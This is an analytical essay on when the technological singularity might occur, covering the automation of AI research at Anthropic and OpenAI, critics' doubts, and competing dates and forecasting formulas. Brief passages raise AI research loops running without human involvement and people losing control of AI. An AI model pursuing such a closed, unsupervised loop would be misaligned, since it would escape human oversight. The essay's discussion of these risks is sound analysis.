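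In the sequence he finds plausible, growth passes from one exponential to a faster one as the rounds get shorter, and eventually levels off. The phase of shortening rounds stands out from the phases before and after it, although nothing becomes infinite. If that phase lasted only two or three years, it would be short enough to date, and the single-event view would be right even though the curve has no break.

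It may be hard to recognize that phase while it is happening. An end date depends on how f(A) behaves over the whole range of A, so Ord argues that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the form of the curve. A rising growth rate is some evidence for an explosion, but the rate could also settle at a new level. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times. He also points out that a loop can be dangerous without changing the shape of the curve. If AI made research ten times as fast, people would have to deal with a decade of progress every year.

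### How much AI research AI does

We can learn little from public tests about whether the loop has started. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model must reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data. The best systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later. But a test like this doesn't measure whether anyone's research is going faster, which requires figures from inside the companies.

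By Anthropic's own measure, its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), leading a task means completing most of it from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The measure gives more weight to tasks that take people longer, and it relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

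OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that in mid-August the company's coding agents, programs that carry out research tasks on their own, ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, the agents had run for less time than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and by October, $2,400. But people still steered much of the work. More than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal part of the agents' output.

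The company followed this up in November. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents' success rate without any help had risen from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it had risen from 13 percent to 35 percent. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the results were very uneven, with the agents failing at 75 percent of complex coding tasks related to running finished models. Researchers had also changed which tasks they delegated, so The Rundown AI warns that better choices may explain part of the rise.

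A simple formula connects the share of work that AI does to the speed of progress. Suppose AI does a share s of the work instantly, and people do the rest no faster than before. Research then becomes at most 1/(1 − s) times as fast:

| Share of the work AI does | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

According to The Rundown AI, METR's November report found that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. If AI assistance explained all of the increase, Claude's share under this formula would have to be at least 47 percent, well above the 26 percent that Anthropic reported for August. The gap could arise because Claude's share rose after August, because Claude also helps with tasks that people lead, or because AI can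 run experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for. METR's estimate may also be too high. It was based on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks, without a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

The table also shows how a steady trend could produce a decisive moment. If the share rose by the same number of percentage points every month, the possible speed-up would follow a hyperbola, growing without limit as the share approached 100 percent. Going from 90 to 99 percent would multiply the speed by ten, as much as the entire rise from zero to 90 percent.

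### Why automating tasks may not speed up progress

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who writes on Substack as aisnakeoil, expects people to keep those last few percent. In September 2026 he replied to readers who took Anthropic's chart as a sign of an intelligence explosion. He objected that they were conflating several things, including handing over a task, automating the whole process and making faster progress.

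His main precedent is software. A year earlier, many people had expected that once AI could write nearly all of a company's code, output would increase dramatically and software engineers would become obsolete. Many teams have since reached that point and ship software moderately faster, but companies still need engineers, and he finds it unclear whether users are better off. He thinks AI research will probably follow the same pattern, with no sudden change as the automated share approaches 100 percent.

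He expects this because people can give a piece of work to AI once they understand it well enough to specify it as a task. People are left with the work between the tasks, which is hard to define but still essential. On this view, Anthropic's share could reach 100 percent while people still limited the pace of research, because the share would leave out work that nobody had managed to describe as a task. The formula would then overstate the speed-up.

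Narayanan also describes what he calls the production-progress paradox. Individual scientists have become more productive, while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas. Real progress is also clear only in hindsight, so companies may be improving what they can measure instead.

METR's report, which came out several weeks later, is some evidence against him, because it measured how fast the models were improving rather than how many tasks AI had completed. But the improvement was on tasks with clear answers. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers.

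OpenAI's researchers are less sure that people will keep the difficult part of the work. In interviews, they criticized the agents' research judgment and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said an agent had helped produce key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last. Narayanan thinks people should deliberately keep that part of the work, because a process that runs entirely without them would be much harder to control. He would like regulators to focus on that closed loop.

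### A surge and a fog

Several people had raised similar doubts in 1998. The philosopher Max More accepted that somebody would build human-level AI, but he questioned whether superintelligence would follow quickly. He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence and had not worked out how to build a smarter mind. A machine that thought like a person but much faster would still have to run experiments and wait for the results.

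More also doubted that superintelligence would change the world within days or weeks. It would need money and the cooperation of people and companies, and it would mostly have to work at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganize. He therefore expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", with progress faster than ever but without a sudden break.

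Max More wrote that even if superintelligence appeared suddenly, its effects on the world would be continuous. By Vinge's definition, its arrival would still be the singularity, however slowly everyone else felt it. In More's view, the speed of the effects would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed people, and a few of them would make little difference. His point about small numbers looks less reassuring now that OpenAI's agents work several times as many hours as its researchers, although those agents are far from superintelligent.

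Hanson also objected in 1998 to Vinge's description of an "opaque wall across the future". Vinge had compared people trying to understand superhuman minds to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail because they cannot think abstractly at all. He thought humans had crossed the important threshold when they acquired general language, and could therefore understand a good deal about minds more capable than their own. In his view, our picture of the future "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual".

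The difference matters because only a wall has a definite position. Another participant made the same idea more precise by treating prediction as a matter of probability. Before the 1996 American election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence justified giving him a very high chance. Similarly, someone can rule out some futures without knowing which one will happen. For example, even a superintelligence probably cannot send a signal faster than light. Hanson allowed that new kinds of mind might "somewhat thicken the fog". If they thickened it a great deal within a few years, the predictable horizon would shorten abruptly without reaching zero.

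Kapoor and colleagues now argue much as More did. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace set by how quickly people and organizations change. Narayanan and Kapoor had already defended a version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. Anthropic partly agrees. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company says it has no good intuitions about a future in which AI designs its own successors. But it says that even then, learning what a drug does over decades of use would still take decades, and elections could not come earlier than a constitution allows.

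More treated the slowness of institutions mainly as a reason to expect gradual change, while Kapoor and colleagues also ask which delays people could remove. In medicine, one of their examples, AI may discover drugs faster, but clinical trials take years, partly because of safety risks and partly because of regulation. They ask what prevents more drugs from being tested by computer simulation, and how regulators could change their procedures. If such a reform succeeded, drugs that had been waiting years for trials might reach patients within a short time. Patients would then experience a sudden change, and its date would depend on the regulators, even if the AI behind the drugs had improved smoothly.

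## Why do people give such different dates for the singularity?

People's dates for the singularity range from the nineteenth century to 2045. Even a smooth advance in AI can reach different people in different years, so they will disagree a little about when the world changed, but that doesn't explain such a wide range.

The earliest date comes from the statistician Cosma Shalizi. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), a short blog post he introduced as a "semi-crank pet notion", he wrote that the singularity was the industrial revolution and that it was "over by the close of 1918".

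Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, wrote, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He gave specific years because Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and anyone can repeat a forecast of "within thirty years" forever. Kurzweil's date is 2045. By then, he told WNYC Studios, people will have become hybrids of biological and machine intelligence and will have "multiplied the overall intelligence of the human/machine civilization a billionfold".

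In 2026 several people who run or helped to found AI companies, including Altman, said that the singularity had started. LaPresse (2026) reported in January that Elon Musk, the head of xAI and Tesla, had said on a podcast that "we have entered the technological singularity". In May Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, ended Google's developer conference by saying, "We're at the foothills of the singularity." He later explained the remark to Albergotti (2026) in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*. On 17 October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told economists and bankers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok that the year had brought "convincing evidence that it has now begun". He published the lecture as *Import AI 477* (2026).

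| Who | Date | What makes it the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Shalizi | The long nineteenth century, over by the end of 1918 | A break with all earlier human life |
| Vinge | Between 2005 and 2030 | The creation of an intelligence greater than human |
| Kurzweil | 2045 | Human and machine intelligence merge and grow a billionfold |
| Musk | Already under way in January 2026 | AI overtakes human intelligence and passes a point of no return |
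| Hassabis | Beginning in 2026 | An era in which AI agents start to work and speed up science |
| Clark | Begun by October 2026 | AI speeds up science until people struggle to keep up |

### Disagreements about the word

Shalizi and Kurzweil could agree on every fact about the past and every forecast about computers and still date the singularity more than a century apart. Shalizi lists the changes people expect from a singularity and finds that industrialization had already produced them. Technology grew exponentially, and so unpredictably that even geniuses failed at long-term forecasts. The old limits of distance and time disappeared, people embraced a fusion with machines, and society and the way people thought changed profoundly.

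The oddest item on the list is the creation of vast, inhuman information-processing systems, which Shalizi identifies as markets and modern bureaucracies. Vinge might have had some sympathy for this idea, since he thought a large computer network and its users could "wake up" together as a superhuman intelligence. But Shalizi wrote that markets and bureaucracies "are not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence", so they fail Vinge's test. Vinge later compared the singularity with the printing press, agriculture and fire, and decided the closest analogy was perhaps the rise of humans among the animals.

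Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, argues that no past transition was a singularity in the strict sense, because societies eventually learned to govern each one through new norms and institutions. Shalizi counts bureaucracies as part of the upheaval, but Makrehchi would presumably count them among the institutions that helped societies govern it.

Even people who share a definition can still give different dates. The economist Brad DeLong takes up Shalizi's idea but divides the change into a stage that opened up the possibilities, from 1750 to 1870, and a stage that set the new patterns of life, from 1870 to 2010. His version takes 260 years, which makes it hard to call an event, and ends 92 years after Shalizi's.

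Clark quoted Vinge in his lecture but defines the singularity differently. For Clark, it is AI making science and technology advance much faster. Vinge also expected faster progress, but as a consequence of superhuman minds. Without such minds, he wrote, there would be only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". If AI that was still worse than people at many things made science ten times as fast, that would be a singularity by Clark's definition but not by Vinge's.

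### Disagreements about facts

Whether science is speeding up is a factual question. Clark said that for half a century most countries had employed more and more researchers while each researcher produced less. If AI has reversed this, the change should be visible in the output of science as a whole.

Clark's examples of AI doing research are impressive, but they don't measure how fast research as a whole is moving. AI systems have been used on famous mathematical problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, and have often supplied the central insight. Researchers have used AI to design viruses from scratch, and AI can increasingly run laboratory equipment. Clark presented the general speed-up mostly as something to expect "in the coming years". The measurements of faster progress inside AI companies bear on his claim more directly, though they cover only one field.

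Musk's announcements are harder to reconcile with his own forecasts. In January he called the singularity "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon". About two weeks later, according to PPC Land, he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2026 or in 2027, and smarter than all of humanity together by about 2030 or 2031. If the singularity is the moment AI overtakes people, these forecasts imply that he announced it at least several months too early.

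At the end of January, Elon Musk called Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post messages to each other, "just the very early stages of the singularity" (Ma, 2026, *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*). Ma noted that people may have written or prompted some of the most sensational posts. Musk welcomed everyone to the singularity again on 22 November. According to a news story that a forum user reposted as *Welcome to the Singularity* (2026), he did so once because of a claimed safety improvement in Tesla's driving software and once because "unequivocal super intelligence" had arrived. These statements could all be true if the singularity is a long process with many stages, but not if it is a point of no return, which people can pass only once.

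Hassabis avoids the problem by using the word for a period. He told Albergotti that to him it "means the era that we're in", which has no sharp boundary. He does give dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that in June he expected AGI in three to five years, and in October in two to three. The middle of his range moved from mid-2030 to the spring of 2029, about 14 months earlier. He seems to have kept the same definition and changed his mind about the facts.

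All three men also had a stake in AI. Musk's podcast came out as xAI closed a $20 billion funding round, and Hassabis was speaking at the end of two hours of product announcements. Clark acknowledged that he was helping to bring about the developments in AI that he described. These interests are a reason to give more weight to the evidence the men cite than to their agreement, though they don't make the men wrong.

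### Why 2045?

Kurzweil's date depends partly on facts and partly on where he chose to put a threshold. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the calculation from his 2005 book:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10^17 calculations a second.
2. The world will be spending at least $10^12 a year on computing, enough for a billion such purchases. Each year's new machines will therefore add at least 10^26 calculations a second.
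3. All living human brains together also perform about 10^26 calculations a second.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone will buy 10^26 calculations a second, so each year's new machines will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

Kurzweil places the singularity at the billionfold mark. He decided that step 3, when people start to build the equivalent of the whole human race every year, would not yet expand intelligence profoundly enough. AI Impacts couldn't see why events in the mid-2040s would transform the world if those in the early 2030s would not.

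A factor of a billion is about 30 doublings. To fit into roughly 15 years, they must happen every six months, so each factor of a thousand takes about five years. If Kurzweil had required machines to match human brains a thousand times over, he would have dated the singularity to around 2035, and a factor of a million would have put it around 2040.

Kurzweil's date for the singularity has been more stable than his account of what will happen then. According to the publisher's description of his later book, people will connect their brains to AI by 2045 and enhance their intelligence "a millionfold". He may have meant each person's intelligence this time, rather than the total. In Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, he describes 2045 as the point "where we no longer have control of AI", which is not obviously the same as merging with it.

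### Can anyone notice it from inside?

In his essay on The Technium, Kelly offers another explanation for the confusion. He argues that nobody can perceive this kind of transition while it is happening. A single neuron could not imagine a mind, and if it could watch the brain grow, it would see only more neurons slowly gathering.

Kelly thinks people can only recognize a new level of organization after they have reached it. His example is cavemen who can't notice that they have begun to talk. It comes from a friend's story in which one caveman announces the news and another suggests he has been drinking again. When Kelly told the investor Esther Dyson the idea, she compared it to waking up, since a dreamer doesn't know that being awake is possible.

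If Kelly is right, the people announcing a singularity in 2026 must have noticed something other than the singularity. But he also writes that the coming shift is "real", and it is hard to see how he could know that while living through it.

The industrial revolution is a good test because Shalizi identifies it as the singularity and people wrote a great deal during it. A character in William Wordsworth's poem *The Excursion* (1814) has lived to see "a new and unforeseen creation rise" from the country's labor. In *Signs of the Times* (1829), Thomas Carlyle called his period "the Age of Machinery, in every outward and inward sense of that word" and complained that people had become mechanical in their heads and hearts. In *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845), Friedrich Engels wrote that an industrial revolution had changed the whole of society.

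So people did notice the change. They wrote these descriptions 45, 60 and 76 years after Watt patented his steam engine, all more than 70 years before Shalizi's end date. Engels added that the historical importance of the change was "only now beginning to be recognised", which suggests that Kelly has a point about the early decades.

Thomas Malthus better illustrates Kelly's prediction that faster change will hide "a change in the rules of the game". In 1798 Malthus argued that population growth would always tend to keep most people near subsistence. That had been roughly true for thousands of years, but it stopped being true in Britain within about half a century. Malthus did not foresee this, although he lived among the new machines that caused it.

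The speed of a transition probably matters more than Kelly allows. If language took thousands of generations to develop, no speaker would have noticed much difference between their grandparents' speech and their grandchildren's. Wordsworth was born the year after Watt's patent and could compare the England of his childhood with the England he knew at 44. If AI changes the world within a decade, nearly everyone will remember what life was like before.

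People may be too quick to notice signs of the singularity. In the 1950s, von Neumann talked about ever-accelerating progress. In 1993, Vinge listed symptoms of the approaching singularity, including the faster spread of ideas. When he began writing, his ideas took decades to reach the wider culture, and now they seemed to take eighteen months, although he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age. In 1999, Brand wrote of "the distortion we all feel from the pace of events these years" and reported that some enthusiasts had settled on 2035 as the date. Hassabis said he "really felt" that 2026 was the beginning. They may all have been noticing parts of one long acceleration, as the process view implies, or each generation may feel this way about its own time. Either way, we can't use the feeling to date the singularity.

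### The slow parcel

The feeling also depends on how people spend their days. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, published on 19 October 2026, the Australian economist Quiggin (2026) reprinted his review of Kurzweil's book. He had been reading a discussion of AI and economic growth when he realized he had already written the relevant analysis. He was surprised to find that it dated from 2005, and he thought it had anticipated nearly all the claims people were now making.

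The book took six weeks to reach Quiggin from the United States. His great-grandfather would have waited about as long for one to arrive by steamship, but could not have downloaded shelves of other books in minutes. Quiggin concluded that progress had been extremely rapid for people whose lives centered on computers, but had "slowed to a crawl" everywhere else. He argued that Americans spent more time driving to work and the shops than they had a generation earlier, and that nothing from recent biotechnology had changed lives as much as penicillin or the contraceptive pill.

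He wrote that believers in the singularity tended to answer that slow transport would stop mattering once people could upload their minds and send them at the speed of light, or assemble goods at home from atoms. People who answer this way are assuming the future that is in dispute.

Quiggin's evidence is strong against anyone who claimed in 2005 that a general transformation was already under way. It is much weaker against Vinge, because somebody could build a superhuman mind in a world where parcels still take six weeks to arrive.

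His new subtitle says that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away, a joke about forecasts whose dates keep receding. Some such forecasts have failed. Good, for example, thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. But Kurzweil has kept his date, which was 40 years away in 2005 and is 19 years away now, and Hassabis has moved his earlier. Vinge's predicted range runs until 2030. Kurzweil's claims may have hardly changed since the review, but AI now solves famous problems in mathematics, which it didn't do in 2005.

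### Dates from formulas

One way to avoid relying on feelings is to fit a curve and calculate the date. The American historian Henry Adams tried this. After seeing the machines at the Paris exhibition of 1900, he described himself as lying there with "his historical neck broken by the sudden irruption of forces totally new". His 1909 essay, *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, proposed that each phase of history lasts, in years, the square root of the length of the phase before it.

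Adams dated the mechanical phase from 1600 to 1900 and calculated the length of each later phase, in years, as the square root of the one before. The electrical phase would therefore last a little over 17 years and end in 1917. The next phase would last about four years, and human thought would reach its limit in 1921. He noted that if the mechanical phase lasted another hundred years, thought would reach that limit around 2025.

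Adams's rule also depends on the unit of time. The mechanical phase lasted 30 decades, and the square root of 30 is about 5.5, so in decades the rule would have the electrical phase run until 1955. Still, Adams is a real example of what Kelly and Schmidhuber only imagined, a historian in an earlier period whose history converged on a date in his near future.

Pedersen (2026), in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, did something similar with modern data. Like von Foerster's doomsday, the date is partly a joke, and it comes with a countdown clock. Cam Pedersen collected five measures of AI progress:

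- scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge
- the amount of text a dollar buys from a model
- the time between major releases
- the number of papers about "emergent" behavior in AI over the previous twelve months
- the share of code that AI writes

Pedersen fitted each one with a hyperbola:

x(t) = k/(T − t) + c

Here T is the end date, and k and c adjust the curve's height to each series. When Pedersen looked for the T that best fitted all five series together, the result was always the latest date the search allowed, so it depended only on where the search stopped. This happens because a hyperbola with a distant end date is almost a straight line. If T is 1,000 years away, the slope changes by only about 1 percent in five years, so the curve fits steady progress as well as a line does.

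Pedersen therefore checked each series separately for a finite T that fitted better than the dates around it. Only the count of papers had one, and it fell on a Tuesday in 2034. Removing that series moves the date to the end of the search range, while removing any other leaves it unchanged. Soon after the post came out, a reader found mistakes in three of the MMLU scores, but correcting them left the date the same to the millisecond.

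The date comes from the series that measures how much researchers write about surprising behavior in AI. Pedersen concluded that "machines are improving at a constant rate" while human excitement accelerates, but that result depends partly on the form of the data. MMLU scores and the share of code cannot go above 100 percent, so neither could follow a hyperbola for long, however good the machines became. The code series also has only two data points, and a formula with two adjustable numbers can fit those perfectly for any end date. For the amount of text per dollar, Pedersen used the logarithm because one very cheap model would otherwise have dominated the fit, and a straight line on that scale represents exponential growth.
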